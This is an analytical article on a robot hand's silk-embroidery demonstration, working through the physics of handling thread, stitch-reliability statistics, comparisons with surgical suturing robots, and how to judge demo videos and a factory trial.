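Twisting the thread (捻线) and lifting it (挑线) are two small skills that come between threading the needle and stitching. Two finger pads twist the thread by pressing on it from opposite sides and sliding past each other, so that it rolls between them. Twist holds the loose filaments together. It also changes how the silk reflects light, so uneven twist would show in the finished picture.

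If the thread rolls without slipping, the number of turns is

turns = s ÷ (2πd)

where s is how far one pad slides past the other and d is the thickness of the thread. The thread rolls across each pad by only half of s, so sliding by 5 mm moves it 2.5 mm and turns a 0.1 mm thread about 8 times. A long stroke can roll it off the edge of the pads. According to Antipov, the fingers have to keep their grip while letting the thread turn. If they press too lightly, the pads skid over it, and if they press too hard, they flatten it and it stops rolling. Rolling the thread back would undo the twist, so something else has to hold it while the pads open and return for the next stroke.

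智东西 also points out that a finger pad deforms and touches an object over an area, whereas a fingertip touches it at a point. This deformation shifts the needle. Suppose each pad gives 1 mm for every newton of force. If one finger stays still and the other presses 0.2 newtons harder, the needle sinks another 0.2 mm into the still finger's pad, which is more than the reported width of the needle's eye. Uneven pressure is worse because it tilts the needle. If one end of a 10 mm pad sinks 0.1 mm further than the other, a needle lying along it tilts by about 0.6 degrees, and its point, 30 mm away, moves 0.3 mm.

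A controller that used only position would get the force wrong instead. With the same pads, a finger 0.2 mm off target changes the squeeze by 0.1 newtons, more than half of the 0.17 newtons needed to hold the thread in the earlier friction example. The hand therefore has to control force and position together. A common solution is to regulate force along the squeeze and position along the slide, then use a camera to correct for any shift. Touch may help less here than in other steps, because the pads lack the fingertips' cameras and have only the coarser touch-sensing points.

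### Lifting a thread

To lift a thread, some fingers move while the others stay still. In a person's hand, a moving finger can drag its neighbours along. This doesn't happen in the OmniHand, because it has a separate motor for each of its movements.

It is hard to keep the other fingers still because the thread connects them to the moving one. Suppose two fingers hold a strand taut across a 40 mm gap and a third lifts its middle by 5 mm. The strand must then span 2√(20² + 5²) = 41.2 mm, about 3 per cent more than before. If the holding fingers stayed still and the strand didn't slip, a solid silk fibre 0.05 mm thick would pull on them with about 0.6 newtons, enough to drag it out of a light grip. The holding fingers therefore have to yield by about a millimetre, or the hand has to leave some slack first. In practice, steady tension matters more than the exact position of these fingers.

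### One stitch

Strands in fine shading are about 0.075 mm wide and lie side by side, so the hand has to correct its aim by eye when it places the needle, as in threading. This works only from above, because when the needle comes up from underneath, the silk hides the point until it emerges. An error is then visible only after the needle has made a hole.

Next, the needle pierces the fabric. Stretched silk dents under the point, then gives way suddenly, and fingers still pushing lurch forward. The needle also needs a much firmer grip than the thread. If piercing takes 0.5 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, each of two fingers must press with at least 0.83 newtons, about five times the minimum for the thread. The same fingers may have to switch between the two grips within seconds.

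The fingers can't follow the needle through the silk, so embroiderers who work at a frame usually keep one hand above it and the other below. A single hand would have to let go, move round the frame and find the needle again. Letting go can also disturb the needle. *STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot whose curved needle often snapped out of line when one gripper released it to the other. The researchers fixed this by levelling the needle's two ends before the handover.

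Then the hand draws the thread through. The distance shrinks with every stitch, because each one uses up some thread. Hari and colleagues calculate it as

Dᵢ = n·d − (i − 1)·d

where n is the number of planned stitches, d is the thread that each one uses, and i is the number of the current stitch. For 50 embroidery stitches that use 8 mm each, the first pull is 400 mm and the last 8 mm. The long pulls need the arm as well as the fingers. Distance alone can't finish the job, though, since an error of a millimetre leaves either a visible loop or a pucker. For the last part of the pull, the robot has to go by tension.

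Finally, the hand has to prepare for the next stitch. 智东西 says this means leaving a suitable position and enough slack, and correcting any errors with small fingertip movements. If a strand lies across the next needle hole, it can tangle or the needle can split it.

### What the robot and Fu each did

智东西 doesn't say which stitches the hand made and which Fu made when they stitched together, how many the hand made, or whether Fu repaired any. Agilink's press release lists stitching among the skills Fu taught the hand, so the hand probably drove the needle at least some of the time.

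Fu and the robot could have taken turns, each making whole stitches. Fu could have worked below the frame, catching the needle and sending it back up, so that the robot didn't have to do the handover or the blind upward stitch. Or she could have placed the needle and left the robot to pull it through. The robot would have done everything a stitch involves only in the first case.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a clear account of how a person and a robot share work. The surgeon drives the needle through a silicone model of skin, pulls the thread through and tightens the stitch. The robot, acting as the surgeon's assistant, then grasps the thread and keeps it taut while the surgeon makes the next stitch. The robot is a cheap arm with a simple two-jaw gripper, and it learned the task from 160 teleoperated demonstrations,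 less than an hour of recordings.

The best policy grasped a stationary thread in 15 of 20 trials on its own and handled 23 of 25 stitches with a surgeon. The gap could be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues also explain it by the surgeon's freedom to nudge the thread a few millimetres, as people do for any assistant. A skilled partner can unintentionally make a robot look more reliable than it is, and Fu may have done so for Agilink's hand.

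Most of the robot's misses came from misjudging how far away the thread was. It succeeded in 9 of 20 trials with only the camera on its arm, and in 3 with only the camera at the side. The thread was surgical silk of a standard size at least 0.2 mm thick, so a split embroidery strand would be even harder to locate.

### Why a hundred stitches are harder than one

If every stitch succeeds with probability p, and one stitch doesn't affect another, the chance of n stitches in a row without a fault is

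P = pⁿ

| Success per stitch | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A robot that gets 99 stitches out of 100 right would usually spoil a row of 100. Errors also compound within a stitch. If placing, piercing, passing, drawing and preparing each work 99 per cent of the time, a whole stitch works 95 per cent of the time, and the chance of 100 good stitches in a row is under 1 per cent.

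Making each movement more reliable is one way out. The other is to notice errors and repair them. If the robot repairs a fraction r of its faults, the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If each stitch has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, repairing half the faults raises the chance of finishing 100 stitches from 37 to 61 per cent, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90 per cent. Not every fault can be repaired cleanly, because unpicking a stitch can leave a hole in the silk or fray the strand.

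The formula fits the surgical experiment quite well. At 92 per cent per stitch, a round of five should succeed 66 per cent of the time, and three of the five rounds did. But both failures came on the fifth stitch. If all five stitches were equally hard, two failures would both fall there only about 4 per cent of the time, so later stitches may have been harder, although two failures are too few to be sure. Embroidery could well have the same problem, since 智东西 stresses that each stitch sets the conditions for the next. A success rate measured on single stitches, each with a fresh set-up, would then overstate the chance of finishing a long row.

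Other work with cloth shows a similar drop. In *FabricBench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks with clothes, silk and bags, the best policy succeeded 77 per cent of the time on average, but no policy exceeded 36 per cent on the long task of folding a T-shirt.

### Robots that suture

Surgical suturing is the well-measured robot task most similar to embroidery. In *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot had to pick up a needle, drive it through a practice pad, pull the thread through and tie a knot. The robot's policies learned from 1,890 demonstrations, 454 of which began in a failed state and showed how to recover.

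| Step | Successes of the best policy |
|---|---|
| Pick up the needle | 9 of 10 |
| Drive it through both sides of the wound | 8 of 10 |
| Pull the thread through | 4 of 10 |
| Tie the knot | 9 of 10 |
| All four without help | 3 of 10 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 26 per cent, close to the 3 in 10 observed. The weakest step was pulling the needle and thread through, which embroidery also needs at every stitch. That step succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts in a separate comparison with the same kind of policy, so bad luck may explain part of the low score. When Haworth and colleagues changed the lighting, the tools or the shape of the wound, the policy completed no sutures from start to finish.

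A newer model in *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), trained on a large collection of medical robot data, completed the whole suture 25 per cent of the time. It beat the older kind of policy on the same test, so scoring below the earlier 3 in 10 doesn't mean it is worse. It averaged 64 per cent across 29 separate subtasks, so it too was much better at single steps than at the full sequence.

The Berkeley robot in *STITCH 2.0* makes several stitches in a row. It uses programmed movements guided by cameras instead of a single learned policy. The earlier version, in *STITCH* (2024), often dropped the needle or tangled the thread. Hari and colleagues ran 15 trials with each version, each calling for six stitches.

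| | Original STITCH | STITCH 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stitches completed without help | 2.93 of 6 | 4.87 of 6 |
| Average with up to two human corrections | 4.47 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Planned stitches that closed the wound, without help | 22% | 74% |
| Average time per stitch, without help | 159 seconds | 99 seconds |

The newer robot completed, without help, 87 per cent of the stitches it attempted. Its 11 failures suggest that it finished only 4 of the 15 trials alone. In five of the failures, the needle missed the pad or entered it in a way that kept the robot from pulling it out. A misaligned needle caused three more, and problems with the thread caused the other three. When a trial could not continue, a person straightened the needle, untangled the thread, freed it from a gripper or replaced a dropped needle.

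Much of the improvement came from handling the thread better. If the thread lies behind the needle when the robot pulls it out, it tangles or locks the stitch. One gripper therefore lifts the thread and holds it aside, while the other clears it from the far side of the wound. These movements mattered at least as much as the improved needle tracking. Removing them lowered the average from 4.87 stitches to 2.87, while removing the improved tracking instead lowered it to 3.20.

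A surgeon takes 5 to 10 seconds per stitch. The robot spends nearly two thirds of its time estimating the needle's position, because it makes one estimate a second and needs 10 to 15 before each important movement. At its current speed and failure rate, it would take about 275 hours to embroider a picture of 10,000 stitches and would fail about 1,300 times.

Other surgical teams have found thread just as troublesome. For the experiments in *FlowScope* (2026), the researchers cut it short so that their robot could pick up and regrasp the needle more easily, and left thread of the proper length for later work. Thread can also help a robot find a needle it has dropped. The robot in *Reeling It In* follows the thread to the needle, and recovered it in over 95 per cent of simple cases and 70 per cent of those with loops and overlaps. It swings the thread upwards in an arc before lifting, so that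 the needle doesn't drag across the tissue. An embroidery robot could use the same movement to avoid scratching the silk.

Suturing is harder than embroidery in some ways. The needle is curved and has to turn as it passes through thick, soft tissue, and the thread has to pull the two sides of a wound together. Embroidery fabric is thin and stretched flat, so a straight needle can go directly through it.

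But a wound needs far fewer stitches than a picture, its thread is thicker, and it tolerates larger errors. The best policy in *SutureBot* inserted the needle an average of 1.5 mm from its target. That may be acceptable on a practice pad, but it is about 20 times the width of a fine silk strand. Embroidery stitches also have to look right beside their neighbours, while a suture only has to hold. These results don't measure how well Agilink's hand stitches, but they make a long, faultless run by the hand alone seem unlikely unless it can repair its errors well.

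### The logo stitched by TARS

The Shanghai company TARS Robotics, then less than a year old, had already shown a robot embroidering at a live event on 22 December 2025. The humanoid robot threaded a needle and stitched a logo with both hands, as Ngo (2025) reported in *China's TARS humanoid robot becomes world's first to achieve two-handed stitching*.

TARS's press release, reproduced in Plant Automation Technology's *TARS Demonstrates a Robot That Can Perform Hand Embroidery* (2025), credits two of the company's own systems for the embroidery. SenseHub records people doing real tasks, and a model called AWE 2.0 learns from these recordings to control the robot. Ding Wenchao, TARS's chief scientist, describes a "leap forward in task success rates", but the release gives no rates. It also omits the number of stitches, the thread type, the needle size and whether a person helped.

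Agilink's lessons include mounting the fabric and splitting silk, neither of which appears in TARS's account. TARS's robot used its own two hands to get the needle from one side of the fabric to the other, while Agilink's hand stitched alongside a master.

TARS also showed threading and stitching as one long task in front of an audience, which tests the sequence better than separate clips do. How much better depends on the number of stitches. If the robot made 50 in a row without a fault or any help, a success rate below about 94 per cent per stitch would be unlikely, because a less reliable robot would complete such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. If the logo took only ten stitches, the same reasoning would rule out only rates below about 74 per cent.

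## How to judge the demonstration

A film such as Agilink's shows that a robot did something at least once, under conditions its maker chose. Off camera, people may have steered the hand, prepared the silk or discarded failed takes. 智东西 reports that the footage is live, but that doesn't establish whether a person controlled the hand or how often it failed.

### Who controlled the hand

During filming, the hand may have run a learned policy, followed an operator's glove movements or replayed a recorded path, and it may have switched between these from one step to the next. If somebody moves the needle a few millimetres just before the thread arrives, a replayed path will miss the eye. A learned policy or an operator might correct the aim, so passing this test rules out only a replay. A wide shot of the room is weak evidence that there was no operator, since the operator could be in another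 room. In practice, viewers depend on the maker to state how the hand was controlled in each clip.

Agilink hasn't done this, and the clues about whether a policy or an operator controlled the hand differ from step to step. Agilink used reinforcement learning for lifting a thread, which suggests that a policy did at least some of that step. 智东西 says that the hand made the first splits "itself", but it is contrasting them with the later splits, in which Fu took part, so an operator wearing a glove could still have controlled the hand. There is even less evidence for mounting, threading, twisting and stitching.

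### Cuts and playback speed

Cuts in the video matter because they turn one long task into several short ones. Suppose that each of the six steps works half the time. Filming the steps separately would take two attempts per step on average, or 12 in all. Filming all six in a row without a fault would take 64 runs on average, because each run has a 1 in 64 chance of success. A viewer who sees six short clips can't tell whether the robot could do the whole sequence or would almost always fail.

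智东西 describes separate steps and a close-up of the joint stitching, but no continuous run between them, so it is safest to assume the footage was cut. Close-ups also leave out the rest of the table, including anyone who might be steadying the frame.

No source gives the time for any step, or says whether the film plays at normal speed. Robot films often don't. Viewers can sometimes check this for themselves. When Fu and the robot stitch together, her movements serve as a clock, since at double speed she would look hurried. A dangling needle is a more exact one, because it swings like a pendulum:

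time for one swing there and back = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the length of the thread and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With 10 cm of thread, a full swing takes 0.63 seconds, whatever the needle weighs. If the swing takes about 0.3 seconds on screen, the film is running at twice normal speed.

A success at a person's pace also proves more than a slow one. A hand that moves slowly towards the needle has time to measure and correct its aim dozens of times, and the silk hardly moves in the meantime.

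### Preparation, repairs and other threads

Somebody has to prepare the materials, and each step they do removes a way for the robot to fail. In 智东西's description of the threading, the needle is already between the robot's fingers. A person may have put it there with the eye facing the right way, chosen a smooth length of thread, and trimmed and moistened its end. The robot would then only have to move the thread the last few centimetres and through the eye, which is still difficult but much less than an embroiderer does when she takes a needle from a cushion and a thread from a skein.

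Repairs can mislead viewers even more. Suppose a robot succeeds alone 60 per cent of the time, and a helper quietly fixes three quarters of its failures. The work then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and most of the fixes would look like teamwork on film. How often Fu fixed the robot's failures during the joint stitching is unknown.

No source reports testing whether the hand could do the same with a different thread or needle. A policy trained on one red thread under one lamp may have learned to look for something red, and could fail with white thread on white silk even though the handling is the same. The best test changes one thing at a time. A new thread colour mainly tests the cameras, a new thickness also tests the grip, and a needle with a smaller eye tests the aim.

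### What one success proves

Suppose the robot tried to thread the needle once and succeeded. If its true success rate were 5 per cent, this would happen one time in 20. Statisticians conventionally rule out a success rate only if the observed result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time at that rate. One success in one try is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent.

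For n successes in n tries, the lowest compatible success rate p is the one for which

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the highest compatible failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is easy to work out in one's head, but it gives too high a rate when the number of tries is small.

| Tries, all successful | Lowest compatible success rate | Estimate from the rule of three |
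|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 37% | – |
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 60 | 95% | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% |

Российская газета doesn't say how many tests the robot passed. If it passed three, its true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, and if it passed 60, the rate would have to be about 95 per cent or more.

These limits hold only if the tries were alike, if one didn't affect the next, and if somebody decided in advance to count them all. Film crews usually keep going until they have a good take. With a robot that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a crew has a better than even chance of at least one success within 14 tries, and a 95 per cent chance within 59. If Agilink filmed this way, even the 5 per cent limit doesn't apply, and the film shows only that the success rate isn't zero.

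A proper count of successes and failures would not take long. At two minutes each, 60 attempts at threading a needle take two hours. Agilink could announce the number of attempts beforehand, leave the camera running and publish them all.

### The claim of a world first

Российская газета says in its headline that a Chinese robot has embroidered with the finest silk thread for the first time in the world, but the article doesn't compare the hand with any earlier robot. The claim is wrong if it means that no robot had embroidered before, because TARS's humanoid stitched a logo in front of an audience nine months earlier. Computer-controlled embroidery machines, which are robots by a broad definition, predate both by decades.

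A second, weaker counterexample is *Robotic hands catch storm of revolution*, a report from Beijing by Pakistan's state news agency, APP. It lists embroidery among the delicate tasks that robot hands could already do, along with applying eyeshadow and playing the zither. The report is dated 12 May without a year, but it is probably from 2025 because the latest market figures it gives are for 2024. APP doesn't say which hand embroidered or what it made.

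The headline's literal claim is narrower because it covers only the finest silk thread. TARS hasn't said what thread it used, so its logo doesn't refute that claim. But "finest" is doubtful, because embroiderers in Suzhou split silk far beyond 16 strands, and Fu may well have split the thread the robot stitched with.

The narrower claim that this is the first robot hand publicly shown splitting embroidery silk could be true. Neither TARS nor APP mentions splitting in its account, and the claim would stand even though Fu did part of the work. But one earlier film of this would refute it. In the headline of its press release, as Thailand Business News published it, Agilink doesn't claim that the demonstration was a first.

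Makers of robot hands commonly narrow the category until one of them comes first. *半年融资250亿，灵巧手还没跑出“标准手”*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网, compares three such claims. Inspire Robots leads on deliveries, with more than 10,000 hands in 2025. Linkerbot claims over 80 per cent of the world market for hands with more than 15 degrees of freedom. DH-Robotics ranks itself first in China for electric "end effectors", which include ordinary grippers. All three claims can be true at once, but an employee of a leading maker says few outside organisations check the sales figures.

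### The factory trial

Agilink has published much better evidence for a different job. On 29 October 2026, a month after the embroidery film, it showed its factory trial by live link to an audience at an AgiBot event. The workstation is in Shaoxing, at a plant Agilink runs with the motor maker Wolong. A robot there loads a newly built hand, scans its code, clamps it and screws it down, starts the test equipment, then removes the screws and unloads the hand.

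蒋 reports that the robot completes these 72 steps without human intervention, takes 8.5 minutes per round compared with 8 for a skilled worker, and has worked for eight hours continuously with a 98 per cent success rate. These are Agilink's own figures, but they provide several details missing from the embroidery film, such as the robot's speed. The robot also does much of its own preparation, since the 72 steps include loading and clamping.

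Driving the screws is the hardest step. They stay attached to the part they fasten, and wobble by a millimetre or so. As a screw tightens, the screwdriver kicks, and its cable drags on the hand. If the grip shifts by 1 mm, the tip of the screwdriver can move 3 or 4 mm. Wu Mingdong, who leads Agilink's work on model algorithms, told 紫牛新闻 that the company had tried ordinary grippers, but the recoil kept knocking the tool loose. Fixing the screwdriver to the robot's arm would prevent that, but then the arm could not also pick up oddly shaped parts and press buttons.

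The 98 per cent is less certain than it looks. Eight hours is 480 minutes, enough for 56 rounds of 8.5 minutes. If the figure comes from one such run, it rests on about one failure, because 55 successes in 56 rounds is 98.2 per cent. The highest compatible failure rate q is the one at which a run of 56 rounds would have no more than one failure 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − q)⁵⁶ + 56q(1 − q)⁵⁵ = 0.05

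This gives a q of 8.2 per cent, so the true success rate could be as low as 92 per cent. A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, runs from 90 to almost 100 per cent. 蒋 doesn't give the number of rounds. If Agilink instead counted 10 failures in 500 rounds, the lower limit would be above 96 per cent, but 500 rounds would take about 71 hours, or nine eight-hour shifts.

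Even 92 per cent would be impressive for a job this long. If all 72 steps were equally reliable, a 98 per cent success rate for a whole round would mean that only about one step in 3,600 fails and can't be recovered. Many steps, such as scanning a code, must be easy, and the robot can try again when a screw doesn't go in. Automatic retries are a fair way to raise the success rate because nobody has to step in.

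The testers also pushed the robot's arm, shifted the base that holds the part and changed the lighting, and the robot realigned itself without stopping. A robot replaying a recorded path could not have corrected for the push or the shifted base, so this is good evidence that the robot was reacting to its sensors. It is weaker evidence that the robot recovers reliably. If the testers tried each disturbance once, three recoveries in three tries are compatible with a recovery rate of 37 per cent.

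Reports disagree about how close the robot is to regular work. 紫牛新闻 calls the trial a daily operation on a real production line, while 蒋 calls it a proof of concept at a test workstation, which Agilink expected to connect to the line before the end of 2026. 蒋's version is more believable because a workstation already on the line would not need connecting. It is unconfirmed whether Agilink has connected it since.

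Regular work would soon give a better estimate of the success rate. At 8.5 minutes a round, 300 rounds without a failure would take just over five shifts and show a success rate of at least 99 per cent. Showing 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000 faultless rounds, or 53 shifts. 蒋 argues that what matters on a production line is whether the success rate drops after three or six months. A short trial can't show this, however many rounds it includes, because the fingers and gears don't have time to wear.

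Agilink also reports a breakdown rate for its hands, which is easy to confuse with the 98 per cent but appears to count hands that break rather than tasks that fail. According to 蒋, the rate was close to 10 per cent when the company first fitted its hands to complete robots and is now below 0.5 per cent. The article gives no time period for these rates, and losing one hand in 200 every month would be much worse than losing one every year.

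### Whether the skills carry over to other work

Embroidery is unlikely to be Agilink's main business, so the film's value depends largely on what else the hand can do. 智东西 says the sensing, touch and control abilities the hand has proved on silk can carry over to handling clothes and cables at home, and to driving screws and assembling parts in factories. Antipov suggests laying wires and working with flexible or small components. In its closing lines, 智东西 says more cautiously that carrying skills over to other tasks still needs testing in more real settings.

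The claim is plausible because wires, like silk, bend and slip, so a fingertip that can feel a thread slide should be able to feel a cable slide. Cables are also thicker, easier to see and less prone to fraying. The training method probably carries over too. Agilink used reinforcement learning both for lifting threads and for individual factory steps, so its engineers can reuse much of what they learned about collecting data and correcting mistakes.

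It is much less clear that the learned policy carries over to other tasks. Silk embroidery needs a very light touch and movements of less than a millimetre. Pushing a plug into a socket takes a lot of force, and a policy trained only on silk might grip the plug so gently that it slides back through the fingers. Folding a sheet depends mostly on the arms. A hand that can part silk filaments may still be unable to do either task.

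The hardware is another obstacle. The hand in the film is a direct-drive model, while the hands Agilink is now deploying use linkages and, according to 蒋, have few or a moderate number of degrees of freedom. A policy that sends separate commands to 21 motors can't run on such a hand without changes. Software could translate the fingertip movements, except those a simpler hand can't make. Embroidery skills would therefore have to transfer to both a new task and a new hand, unless Agilink waits until its direct-drive hands are reliable enough for factories.

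Touch data may not carry over even between hands with the same type of sensor. Gao Song, who is in charge of robot hands at the Chinese company 超维动力, told 向 that large differences between production batches can act as noise for a model. A fingertip with slightly stiffer skin would dent less under the same thread, and the policy might then make the hand squeeze harder.

Cost will limit where these skills are worth using. According to 东方财富网, direct-drive hands start at about 100,000 yuan on average, while linkage hands usually cost between 10,000 and 50,000. Su Jiuyu, chief executive of the robotics company 玄象机器人, says that top camera-based touch sensors cost about 3,000 yuan per fingertip, or 15,000 for a whole hand. He says some jobs don't need such precision, and a three-fingered gripper or a suction cup is enough for many factory tasks. Agilink's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, partly agrees,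 telling reporters that grippers already do most of the work they are capable of, which leaves 20 to 30 per cent of the work for robot hands.

Housework may suit the OmniHand 3 Ultra better in the long run. 东方财富网 reports that people in the industry consider direct drive the design most likely to reach ordinary homes eventually. But homes vary far more than a workstation where every part arrives in the same clamp. Xinhua's *From robotic arms to dexterous hands China's fingertip skills* (2026), a short report from the World Robot Conference in August, shows robot hands making coffee and sensing a feather. It says the real challenge is making them reliable and useful outside the laboratory and show floor.

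No source reports a test of whether embroidery training helps with any other job. Agilink could run one fairly easily by training two policies on the same small set of wiring demonstrations, one starting from the embroidery policy and the other from scratch, and giving each 20 attempts on the same hand. If the first succeeded 18 times and the second 12, luck alone would produce a lead that large only about 3 per cent of the time. Repeating the comparison on one of the linkage hands would show whether any of the benefit carries over to the hands Agilink is putting to work.
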